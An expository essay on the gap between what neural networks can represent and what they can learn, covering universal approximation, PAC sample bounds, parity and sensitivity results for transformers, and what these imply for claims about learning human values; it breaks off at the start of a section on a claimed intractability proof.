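# Expressivity versus Learnability in Arguments about Learning Human Values

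## Representing a function, having enough data, and finding it in time

A machine-learning system's expressivity is the range of functions it can represent under some setting of its adjustable parameters, whether or not training ever finds that setting. Learnability is about whether a learning procedure finds a good approximation of a wanted function with a feasible amount of data and computation. The distinction matters in a long-running argument about whether AI models can acquire human-like cognition, or human values, from examples. Optimists sometimes cite how much a neural network can represent, and pessimists sometimes cite theorems showing that no feasible algorithm can solve certain learning problems, but neither kind of result settles the argument by itself.

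A neural network is a function built from many simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. Training adjusts the weights, usually by gradient descent, which takes many small steps that each reduce the error on the training examples. The target is the function the learner is meant to acquire. For human values, it might map descriptions of situations to the moral judgements people would make of them. The architecture, which is the arrangement of units before the weights are set, determines the hypothesis class, the set of functions the learner can choose from.

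### What universal approximation leaves out

The best-known result on expressivity is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a version of it for networks with a single hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between input and output. Take any continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube and any tolerance τ > 0. Some network of the form

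G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + θ_N)

then satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < τ at every point x of the cube. Here N is the number of hidden units, the α, w and θ are weights, and σ is any continuous activation function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. Two years later Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that the shape of σ hardly matters. Any continuous, bounded and non-constant function will do.

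Cybenko put no limit on the number of hidden units or the size of the weights, and proved the result by contradiction. If the networks failed to come close to some continuous function, a standard theorem of functional analysis would imply that there is a nonzero measure against which every possible hidden unit integrates to zero, and Cybenko showed that no such measure exists. The proof establishes that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't construct one or give its size or weights. Cybenko acknowledged this, and suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

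*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, shows where the astronomical numbers come from. It works through the obvious construction, which divides the input space into small boxes and has the network output one constant value per box. For a function of one variable whose slope never exceeds 1, ten boxes are enough for an accuracy of 0.1. With twenty variables, the same method takes 10²⁰ boxes, and the network is effectively a lookup table. Continuity alone does not permit anything much better, since a continuous function may vary independently from one box to the next. Structure in the target function helps a great deal. A theorem of Barron's, which Zhao also presents, shows that a network with k hidden units can achieve a squared error of order 1/k on functions that do not oscillate too rapidly, without a grid of boxes. But this theorem,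 too, shows only that such a network exists.

Zhao notes that people sometimes conflate three claims. The first is that a class of networks can approximate any continuous target if the networks may grow without limit. The second is that a network of reasonable size can approximate a particular structured target. The third is that a training algorithm will find such a network from data. Universal approximation supports only the first claim.

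The confusion between representing a function and learning it began early. In his abstract, Hornik describes continuous functions as ones that networks can learn, and in the paper he credits the multilayer architecture with the potential to yield "universal learning machines", although none of the paper's theorems is about learning. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) had been more careful in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. They argued that if a network fails in some application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that is not a deterministic function of the input. That seems right, but "inadequate learning" includes having too little data, having too little computation, and having enough of both but using a training procedure that arrives at a different function.

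Theorists have since described much more precisely what can be computed by transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey these results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). A transformer of fixed depth that answers in one pass, with numerical precision growing only logarithmically in the length of the input, can compute no more than shallow circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can. If it can first write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") whose number grows polynomially with the length of the input, one idealised version solves exactly those yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. By that result, some transformer could do almost anything that people do with a practical algorithm. But Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge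 for the field. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, likewise cautions that standard training may not find a solution even when one exists. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the theoretical literature has studied expressivity rather than learnability. For example, transformers can represent parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) but often fail to learn it.

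### How many examples are enough

Learning theory's standard definition of success is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, define roughly as follows. A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there is a learning algorithm and a number of examples m, depending only on ε and δ, that work for every probability distribution over inputs and every target function in H. Given m independent examples from the distribution, labelled by the target, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1−δ, a function that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. "Approximately" refers to the error ε, and "probably" to the chance of failure δ. The smallest such m is the sample complexity of the class.

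For a finite class the textbook gives a simple bound. It is enough to have

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where |H| is the number of functions in the class, provided that the target is one of them and that the learner returns some function in H that fits every example.

To prove the bound, we call a function bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad function agrees with one random example with probability below 1−ε, and so with all m examples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

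If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner should be right on 90% of new cases with 95% confidence. The confidence requirement adds only about 30 examples, since ln(1/δ) is about 3. The ln|H| term accounts for nearly all the examples needed. If it takes b bits to single out one function in the class, then |H| = 2^b, and each bit adds about seven examples.

Now let H contain every Boolean function of 20 bits, that is, every way of assigning yes or no to strings of 20 zeros and ones. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such strings, and since each can independently receive either answer, the class has 2^1,048,576 members. The bound comes to about 7.3 million examples, which is seven times the number of possible inputs. The bound is somewhat loose, but a direct calculation also gives a number larger than the number of inputs. If the target is an arbitrary function and the inputs are equally likely, a learner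 can only guess at strings it has not seen, and is wrong on about half of them. To get its overall error down to 10%, it must see about 80% of all strings, which takes around 1.7 million random draws and amounts to memorising the function. The obstacle here is the amount of data needed rather than computation, since storing the examples in a table takes little time.

The second case is the reverse. Let H be the functions computed by the 2^1000 programs that are exactly 1,000 bits long. The same formula gives about 6,960 examples, which one person could label in a few weeks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a much larger finite class as an example, made up of all predictors that a C++ program of up to a billion bits could implement. At the same ε and δ, that class needs about seven billion examples, which is a lot but not absurd compared with the amount of text companies use to train language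 models. If the number of examples were the only constraint, it would be feasible to learn almost any program a person could write.

The bound assumes that the learner can find a program that fits the data. Trying the candidates one by one would mean checking about 10³⁰¹ programs. A machine that checked a billion billion per second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The examples may well determine the answer to within 10% while nobody has any way to extract it, a problem known as the computational hardness of learning.

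However, a large number of candidates does not by itself make learning hard. Suppose that each input is a list of 1,000 features, each present or absent, and that the target outputs yes exactly when all the features in some hidden subset are present. There are again 2^1000 candidates, and about 6,960 examples are again enough. The learner can start with all 1,000 features and, for each example with the answer yes, remove every feature the example lacks. The remaining features fit all the data, and a laptop can find them in well under a second. Now suppose that the target is a cipher with a secret 1,000-bit key, and that each example pairs an input with one bit of the cipher's output. The number of candidates is the same, and the same number of examples is enough, but if the cipher is good, no feasible algorithm predicts fresh outputs much better than a coin toss. The size of a class bounds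 the data a learner needs, but the time it needs depends on the structure of the class, which these bounds do not measure.

Some authors include a time limit in the definition of "PAC learnable", though the definition above does not. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, presents the PAC framework, introduced by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, as marking the border between what algorithms can and cannot learn in polynomial time. A theorem that some class is "not learnable" may therefore concern either the data or the time needed, and the reader has to check which.

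The bound also assumes that the target lies in H. Without that assumption, the learner can only hope to come close to the best function in H, and it needs more examples. To ensure that each of the 2^1000 candidates has an error rate on the sample within 0.1 of its true error rate, the corresponding formula in Zhao gives about 34,800 examples, five times as many as when the target is in H. This assumption almost certainly fails for human judgements, since two people can read the same case and disagree, and no function from cases to verdicts can then match both. The bound further assumes that examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the learner will later be tested.

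### Worst cases and particular cases

PAC learning requires an algorithm to succeed for every distribution over inputs and every target in the class. This makes a proof that a class is PAC learnable very strong, but a proof that it isn't is weaker than it sounds. Such a proof is a worst-case result, showing that each algorithm fails on some combination of target and distribution, but not necessarily on most combinations or on any that occur in practice.

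Fixing the distribution can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, as the 20-bit functions show. If only 1,000 of the million or so possible strings ever turn up, two functions that agree on those 1,000 are interchangeable. There are then in effect only 2^1000 functions to tell apart, and 6,960 examples suffice, compared with 7.3 million under the general bound, even though the class of functions has not changed. A claim that holds only for certain distributions is distribution-specific, and a favourable claim of this kind can be true even when a worst-case theorem about the same class is discouraging.

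The favourable claim is still limited, because the learner in this example has learned nothing about the other 1,047,576 strings. If one of them does turn up, the learner's answer is worthless. Likewise, we can't tell from an average error of 10% where the errors fall. They may be spread evenly or all lie in one rare type of situation. For a system that will act on what it has learned about people's values, the rare situations could matter most.

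### Why every learner needs a bias

The learner facing an arbitrary 20-bit function could only memorise, and a cleverer method would not have helped. Suppose it has seen a million of the strings. The remaining 48,576 could carry any of 2^48,576 combinations of answers, all consistent with the data, and for any unseen string exactly half of those combinations give the answer yes. Every rule for predicting the unseen answers therefore does equally well on average over the possible targets. This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems. In the general form that Brcic and Yampolskiy report, all induction algorithms perform equally if every induction problem is equally likely.

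The theorem depends heavily on that condition. If all targets were equally likely, the past would be no guide to the future, and people could not learn either, so the theorem is a poor argument against machine learning in particular. It does show that a successful learner must favour some of the functions that fit its training data over others, in a way that suits the problems it meets. This tendency is called inductive bias. It is unrelated to prejudice and cannot be removed.

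Some of the bias comes from the hypothesis class, because a learner cannot return a function that it cannot represent. With large networks, this explains rather little. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the finite-class bound is over 100 billion examples, yet networks often predict well after training on far fewer examples than they have weights. Zhao recounts experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which deep networks, trained by the usual method, fitted randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Such a class therefore contains functions that fit the training data but are useless on anything else. Since training on real labels tends not to return these functions, something other than the class must be making the selection.

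Which solution a system learns depends partly on the training procedure. Zhao analyses a model small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a learner has two weights, a and b, and a single piece of data, which requires that a + 2b = 2. Infinitely many pairs fit perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero and adjusts a and b directly ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If each weight is instead written as the square of another number, and gradient descent adjusts those numbers from very small starting values, it ends close to a = 0 and b = 1, the non-negative solution with the smallest plain sum. Both set-ups can represent both solutions, and they use the same data and error measure, so the difference in what they learn comes from how the programmer wrote down the weights.

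No one has a comparably neat account for real networks. Zhao warns that the bias may depend on depth, the data and the optimiser, and that even for products of matrices the most natural guess about this bias turned out to be false in general. We largely have to find out by experiment what a network will learn.

### Knowing values and having them

"Learning human values" can mean coming to know them or coming to have them. A system knows human values, in the sense used here, if it correctly predicts people's value judgements. It has them if they guide what it does. A con artist, for example, can know a victim's values very well and use that knowledge against the victim.

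In learning theory, knowing human values and having them are two different targets. Knowing them means learning a map from situations to verdicts, and one can test it like any predictor, by comparing its verdicts with people's. Having them depends on the map from situations to actions, including situations where a different action would get the system more of whatever its training rewarded. A guarantee that the map to verdicts is 90% accurate doesn't guarantee anything about the map to actions. Accurate prediction may well make it easier to train a system that acts well, but that is a further claim and needs its own evidence. Many disputes about whether models have "learned human values" are muddled because one side means verdicts and the other means actions.

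### Four questions and two inferences

For any claim that a model can or cannot learn some target, it helps to put four questions to it separately.

1. Can the architecture represent the target? Universal approximation and its descendants for transformers bear on this, and for most targets of interest the answer is yes, subject to size.
2. Do the data determine the target? There may simply be too few examples. Or the data may be of the wrong kind, so that even an unlimited supply would not single the target out, in which case the target is not identifiable. Someone who only ever sees the sum of two numbers will never learn what the numbers are.
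3. Can any feasible procedure find it? The cipher is a case where the data suffice and the answer is still no.
4. Does training in fact find it? This depends on inductive bias, and a yes to the other three questions does not imply a yes here.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's classification of impossibility theorems makes some of the same distinctions. It has separate categories for indistinguishability, where no amount of data helps; induction, where finite experience leaves too many candidates open; and intractability, where the limit is time or memory. A theorem that proves one type of impossibility is not evidence for another type.

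Two inferences ignore these distinctions and are invalid as they stand. The first is that because some network computes the target, training will produce it. This treats a yes to the first question as a yes to the fourth. The second is that because no feasible algorithm learns every member of some large family, and human cognition or human values belong to that family, no feasible algorithm learns them. This lacks the premise that the human case is among the hard ones, and part of the dispute over a claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable is about whether anyone has supplied that premise. Either conclusion might still be true in a given case, but supporting the first requires showing that the architecture's biases lead to the target, and supporting the second requires showing that this particular target is as hard as the worst case in the family.

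## Parity and other small tasks that transformers can represent but often fail to learn

Parity is the best-studied case of the gap between representing a function and learning it. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In many experiments only some of the bits count, and the learner has to work out which bits those are from labelled examples. With n bits there are 2^n parity functions, one for each subset of positions. Theorists call the problem sparse parity when the learner knows that only a small number k of positions count.

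A very small network can compute any of these functions. Suppose that three bits count, and let s be the number of ones among them. Three hidden units are enough:

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

Here ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the output is 0, 1, 0 and 1, which matches the parity of s. The input weights are 1 for the three relevant bits and 0 for the rest. Each additional relevant bit requires one more hidden unit.

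### Why a nearly correct guess is worth nothing

If we write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one, the parity of a subset S is the product of the bits in S, written χ_S(x). When we multiply the parities of two different subsets, the bits they share cancel, leaving the product of the bits that lie in exactly one of them. When all strings are equally likely, that product is +1 half the time, so any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. This property is called orthogonality. If the hidden subset is {3, 17, 41}, the guess {3, 17, 42} is right half the time, and so is {5, 20, 33}. A learner that changes its guess slightly and checks whether accuracy improved will see no improvement until it finds the exact subset.

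Michael Kearns's statistical-query model, from the 1990s, turns this observation into a lower bound for a large class of learners. The learner in this model can ask for the average of any quantity g(x, y) between −1 and 1, where x is the input and y the label, and it receives an answer accurate to within some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Since y is +1 or −1, we can write g(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x). The average of a(x) doesn't depend on the target, so the hidden subset affects the answer only through the correlation between b and χ_S. Because the parities are orthogonal, the squares of b's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² subsets can have a correlation of τ or more. For every other subset, the average of a(x) is itself an answer within the tolerance, and it gives no information about the subset. With τ = 0.1, a query may therefore eliminate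 only 100 candidates. On 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ candidates, so the learner could need about 10¹³ queries.

The gradient that a network follows in training is also an average over examples. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, applied the argument to it directly. With squared error, the derivative for a weight w is the average of (p(x) − h(x))·∂p/∂w, where p(x) is the network's output and h is the target. The target appears only in its correlation with ∂p/∂w, which is a fixed function once the weights are fixed. The sum-of-squares argument then applies again, and it gives

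Var ≤ G² / |H|

where Var is the variance of the gradient when the target is drawn at random from H, |H| is the number of candidate targets, and G² bounds the average squared size of the network's derivatives. For arbitrary parities on 30 bits |H| is 2³⁰, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than G/32,768. The bound holds for every architecture. In the accompanying experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks that were wide enough to represent every parity function on their inputs. The more input bits there were, the lower the accuracy after a fixed number of steps, and at around 30 bits it no longer rose above chance in reasonable time.

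This argument applies to gradients that are averaged over many examples and known only approximately. Gradients on single examples contain much more information, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) showed that training can use it. With small enough batches and a carefully designed starting point, which does not depend on the hidden subset, gradient training learns parities in polynomial time. So the theorem helps to explain why ordinary forms of gradient training fail, but it doesn't show that every form must fail.

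### Three relevant bits out of fifty

Sparse parity is less difficult, and a small case shows the difference between data and computation. If the parity depends on 3 of 50 bits, there are 50·49·48/6 = 19,600 possible subsets, so identifying the right one takes only about 14 bits of information. A wrong subset has a 1/2 chance of matching the label on each random example, so after 21 examples the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit them all is 19,599/2²¹, or about 0.01. A program can test all 19,600 subsets against 21 examples almost instantly.

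Gradient training can also solve this problem, though it needs far more examples. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network configurations on strings of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, where the answer depended on only k = 2, 3 or 4 of them. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. This is close to optimal, because the statistical-query bound implies that gradient descent with constant noise needs a number of steps of this form on any architecture. The exponent got worse on larger problems.

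With three relevant bits out of 50, n³ is a manageable number (125,000). With ten relevant bits, there are about ten billion possible subsets, half a million times as many as with three, but identifying one takes only 33 bits of information, up from 14.

The training curves stay nearly flat for a long time, and then the error suddenly drops. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that the network isn't just searching at random until it gets lucky. In a million runs, none succeeded very early, whereas some random searches would have. Their analysis shows that the gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. In the simplest version, with an even number k of relevant bits among n, the gradient for a relevant bit's weight measures how strongly the majority vote of all the bits correlates with a parity of k − 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit, the parity has k + 1 bits and the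 correlation is weaker. The difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so the learner needs on the order of n^(k−1) examples to detect it. For four relevant bits among about 50, that means roughly 125,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, although 18 bits of information would identify the subset.

This agrees with the variance bound. For 3 bits out of 50, |H| is 19,600, so the target-dependent part of the gradient can be as large as G/140, which is small but detectable. Barak and colleagues also found that networks could learn from fewer examples if they trained on them many times. The networks first memorised the training set, and only much later began to answer correctly on new strings.

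### A different learner and a little noise

This difficulty disappears if the learner uses Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be unknowns that are 1 if the corresponding bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. An example 110 with parity 1 gives the equation v₁ + v₂ = 1, where only oddness and evenness matter. If the learner also sees 011 with parity 1 and 111 with parity 0, subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1. The second equation then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1. With 50 bits, 57 random examples determine the subset more than 99% of the time, and a laptop solves the equations instantly. The method works for any of the 2⁵⁰ parities, sparse or not. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that usually returns the same answer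 when rerun on fresh examples.

Parity without noise is therefore hard only for certain learners. Gaussian elimination avoids the statistical-query bound because it uses the exact label of each example rather than averages. For the same reason, it fails when some labels are wrong. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, the sum of 25 equations is correct only 50.2% of the time, and elimination on 50 unknowns has to combine about that many equations. A few hundred noisy examples would still determine the subset, but nobody knows a fast way to find it.

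No one knows whether a fast algorithm for noisy parity exists, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that none does. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) still assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (September 2026) cites a 2003 algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that is faster than trying every subset but slower than any polynomial, though the paper's own argument does not depend on that algorithm. The AI-generated cryptography papers that Anthropic released on 30 November concern lattices, a different basis for encryption. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one of the four papers describes new quantum attacks, which pose no immediate threat, and the other three support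 the security of lattice schemes. The statistical-query bound and the gradient bound are theorems, so they would still hold if someone found a fast algorithm for noisy parity.

### Sensitivity and the parity of a whole string

The gradient argument applies only when the bits that count are unknown. It can't explain why transformers have trouble with the parity of the entire string, because that task has only one possible target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves note that a suitable recurrent network, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, can solve this fixed version of the problem.

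Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation specific to transformers. They define the average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function on n bits as the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all strings. Parity has an average sensitivity of n because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority (whether more than half of the bits are ones) changes only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal, and its average sensitivity grows as √n, reaching about 8 for strings of 100 bits. A function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

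A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, a mechanism called attention. In an average over a long string, a single bit barely affects the result, so to compute parity the network must greatly amplify tiny differences. It can do this through layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its own spread and so magnifies everything when the spread is close to zero. But then a small change in the weights changes the spread, and the amplification changes with it. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the string length n, even a tiny random change to its weights will substantially alter its outputs on long enough strings. For a sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity, the mean squared change in output is close to 1 or more, which is as bad as replacing the model with one that always outputs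 0, halfway between the two answers −1 and +1.

Good weight settings for parity are thus isolated points surrounded by bad ones. This fits Hahn and Rofin's report that Chiang and Cholak built a parity transformer by hand in 2022 but could not find such a solution by training.

Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much the outputs of the successful models changed when their weights were perturbed. For parity, this change grew steadily with string length. For majority and two other less sensitive functions, it stayed far lower and hardly grew. In runs on 25-bit parity, the change rose sharply just as the error fell to zero. These runs also show that transformers sometimes learn parity on short strings. The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs, and it describes the region around a solution rather than the path that training takes. It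 makes failure on long strings unsurprising but does not prove that training must fail.

Transformers also have an inductive bias toward functions with low sensitivity, even at random initialisation. In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin drew random yes-or-no functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Across all 1,024 strings, the trained transformers computed functions that were less sensitive than the targets, and the bias was strongest with the fewest training examples. Such a bias doesn't help when the target is random, but it is useful when the target has low sensitivity.

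### Supervising the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy if the learner can write down the running parity after each bit. For the string 1011, the running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each depends only on the parity before it and the next bit, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to output these running parities, and its outputs remained robust to small changes in the weights even at lengths of around 300.

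Intermediate steps help because they replace one highly sensitive target with many insensitive ones. This differs from the gain in expressivity usually discussed for chain of thought, since transformers can already represent parity in a single pass. The training examples have to include the intermediate answers, so somebody must know the right steps and supply them.

The idea predates transformers. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several small images, each showing a line, and asked whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. They trained one version only on the final answer and another on both the answer and the slope of each line. The version trained with slopes did well after 2,500 steps. The other learned much more slowly, and when each input had enough images, it made no visible progress in 20,000 steps.

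In October 2026 Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson reported a similar effect in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, on a task that looks trivial. The model is given a list of the connections in a network of points and must determine whether a particular connection is on it. Small transformers trained only on the final answer failed, even though their architecture could represent the solution. When the training data also labeled each connection on the list as the one in question or not, the models solved the task at five of the six sizes tested, and the best run at the sixth came close. This version also put the question before the list, so the extra labels may not fully explain the improvement.

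The same researchers tested GPT-5 with and without step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, no pretrained model they tested could solve parity at 128 bits. GPT-5 with reasoning solved most of the tasks at that length, including parity.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues ran these tests as part of a larger comparison of seven theories of what transformers can do. They worked out what each theory implies for 19 tasks, with new proofs where the literature had gaps, and then trained transformers to see which predictions held. The tasks include majority and parity, looking up the symbol at a given position, functions of a few hidden positions, binary addition, matching brackets, chains of lookups and questions about networks of points. Six of the theories are about expressivity, and the seventh, the sensitivity account, is about learning.

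For the main experiment, they trained four-layer transformers from scratch on inputs of size 8 to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 training examples. Each setting had five runs of 2,048 training steps. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%, and counted a task as easy if at least one run reached 90% at size 256. In a second experiment, they trained models on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. In a third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, with reasoning turned off and three worked examples in the prompt. The table shows how many predictions matched the outcome in each experiment.

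| Theory | How it models a transformer | Parity | Same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention picks out a single earlier position | hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that compare a sum to a threshold | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
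| C-RASP | Program that moves information only by counting earlier positions | hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Narrow channel from the earlier to the later part of the input | easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Task is hard if average sensitivity grows in proportion to size | hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

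Predictions that a task is hard were correct much more often than predictions that it is easy. Across all seven theories in the first experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. This would be expected if expressivity is necessary but not sufficient for learning. A theory often implies that a task is easy because someone has constructed a suitable transformer by hand, or because the theory merely fails to rule one out.

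However, 11 of the 19 tasks came out hard, so always predicting "hard" would have scored 11, better than TC⁰ or MPC. The outcomes also depend on the training budget. Accuracy on binary addition was still improving with more data, and other researchers have succeeded at addition by changing how the transformer represents positions. With longer training, some "hard" results might become "easy", which would lower the scores of the theories that most often predict "hard". Parity of two hidden bits counts as easy even though no more than one run in 25 succeeded at sizes of 64 and above.

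C-RASP has the best record but is wrong about some simple tasks. It implies that transformers should struggle to find the last occurrence of a symbol and report what came after it, yet small transformers learn to do this, some even on inputs eight times longer than any they trained on. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the error to C-RASP's restriction to counting. They prove that a single attention head of width m + 2 can look up an item among 2^m, while a C-RASP program for the same task needs size of order 2^m/m. For a million items, the head needs a width of 22 and the program a size of around 50,000.

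Three of the expressivity theories correctly predicted failure on parity, but apparently for the wrong reason. A transformer that cannot express a general rule for all lengths should still be able to memorise the answers for short strings. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each of them about 256 times. Yet accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%, hardly better than chance, which suggests that optimisation failed. Hahn and Rofin did get some transformers to fit parity on much longer strings, so the failure must depend in part on the details of the training set-up.

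Without reasoning, the five pretrained models reliably solved only two kinds of task at size 128, one of which was the connection lookup that small transformers had failed at. They did badly on majority and on looking up a symbol by position, which small transformers learn easily. None of the models was newer than March 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. But the pattern suggests that architecture matters no more than training data and training methods, which none of the seven theories models.

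### From constructions to sample bounds

Some theorists are now trying to derive learning guarantees from expressivity results. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, start from a C-RASP program and a small transformer that implements it. A larger transformer can contain the small one as a part, provided that certain of its weights take particular values. Let M be the number of weights fixed in this way and Q the number of values each weight can take. A random choice of weights then works with probability at least Q^(−M), and

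N ≥ (M ln Q + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough to learn the program with error ε and confidence 1 − δ. The formula closely resembles the bound for finite classes, with M ln Q in place of ln|H|. The gain is that M grows only in proportion to the transformer's depth times its width, whereas the total number of weights grows with the square of the width.

The guarantee is for a learner that picks all its weights at random, checks whether they fit the data, and starts again if they don't. If M were 1,000 and Q were 16, the argument would allow for about 10¹²⁰⁴ attempts. The true number may be smaller, since other weights could compute the same function, but nobody would train a network this way. The result shows that a modest amount of data is enough, but not whether gradient descent finds the solution. It also doesn't apply to parity, which C-RASP cannot express.

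In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient descent can train a simplified one-layer transformer to recover targets that average the inputs at certain fixed positions and then apply a simple transformation. The excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and, in effect, unlimited data. Unlike with parity, a learner that has found two of three positions in an average already predicts better than one that has found none, so the gradient can lead it to the third.

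### When value judgements would resemble parity

Training can fail on a function as easy to write down as parity, but it doesn't follow that it will fail on human value judgements. That inference would require evidence that those judgements share the properties that make parity hard to learn. Even then, the conclusion would only be about whether a model can learn to predict people's verdicts, not whether it would adopt their values.

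The most important of these properties is that partial knowledge is useless. If values had this property, a learner that knew an act was deliberate, injured someone and lacked the victim's consent, but missed one other relevant fact, would do no better than chance at predicting whether people condemn the act. That seems plainly false of ordinary cases. Most considerations shift the odds of a verdict on their own, and gradient descent can use that sort of signal.

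The distribution of cases also matters. Orthogonality holds when all strings are equally likely. If each bit has only a 10% chance of being a one, the guess {3, 17, 42} agrees with the target {3, 17, 41} on 82% of strings, so a near miss is no longer worthless. Real situations are nothing like uniformly random strings, but a non-uniform distribution does not always remove the difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a theorem of Shamir's about targets that oscillate rapidly as a weighted sum of the inputs changes. For those targets, the gradient is nearly uninformative under many smooth distributions, including Gaussians. To apply this result to human values, the critic would need to argue that moral verdicts oscillate in a comparable way.

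The sensitivity argument would apply only if the number of details that could each reverse the verdict grew in proportion to the length of the description. In a long account of a quarrel, most details could change without affecting who was in the wrong. A few could reverse the verdict, such as a "not" or the order of two events, but a function that depends on only a few details has low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin suggest that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data have bounded sensitivity. Their theorem covers only strings of random bits, but *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) mentions later work on non-Boolean functions that linked lower sensitivity to greater robustness.

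Some moral reasoning is structured like parity. Killing is wrong, except in self-defence, except when the defender provoked the attack, except when the defender had since tried to withdraw. Each exception reverses the one before, so the verdict depends on whether an odd or an even number of them apply. Most cases involve at most one exception, so a learner that ignored any further exceptions would have high average accuracy but get the complicated cases wrong. But in court judgments and everyday arguments, people often state such exceptions one at a time and explain what each one changes, which is close to the intermediate supervision that makes parity learnable.

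## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Hardness results about parity bear on human judgement only if someone shows that human judgement resembles parity. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove directly that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if no algorithm can solve every instance of it in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size.

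Van Rooij and colleagues don't deny that human thought is a form of computation. They want cognitive scientists to use the theory of computation to state and criticise theories of the mind. They object when researchers treat a machine that imitates people as an explanation of how people think, and they use the proof to argue that machine learning cannot feasibly produce a good enough imitation.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

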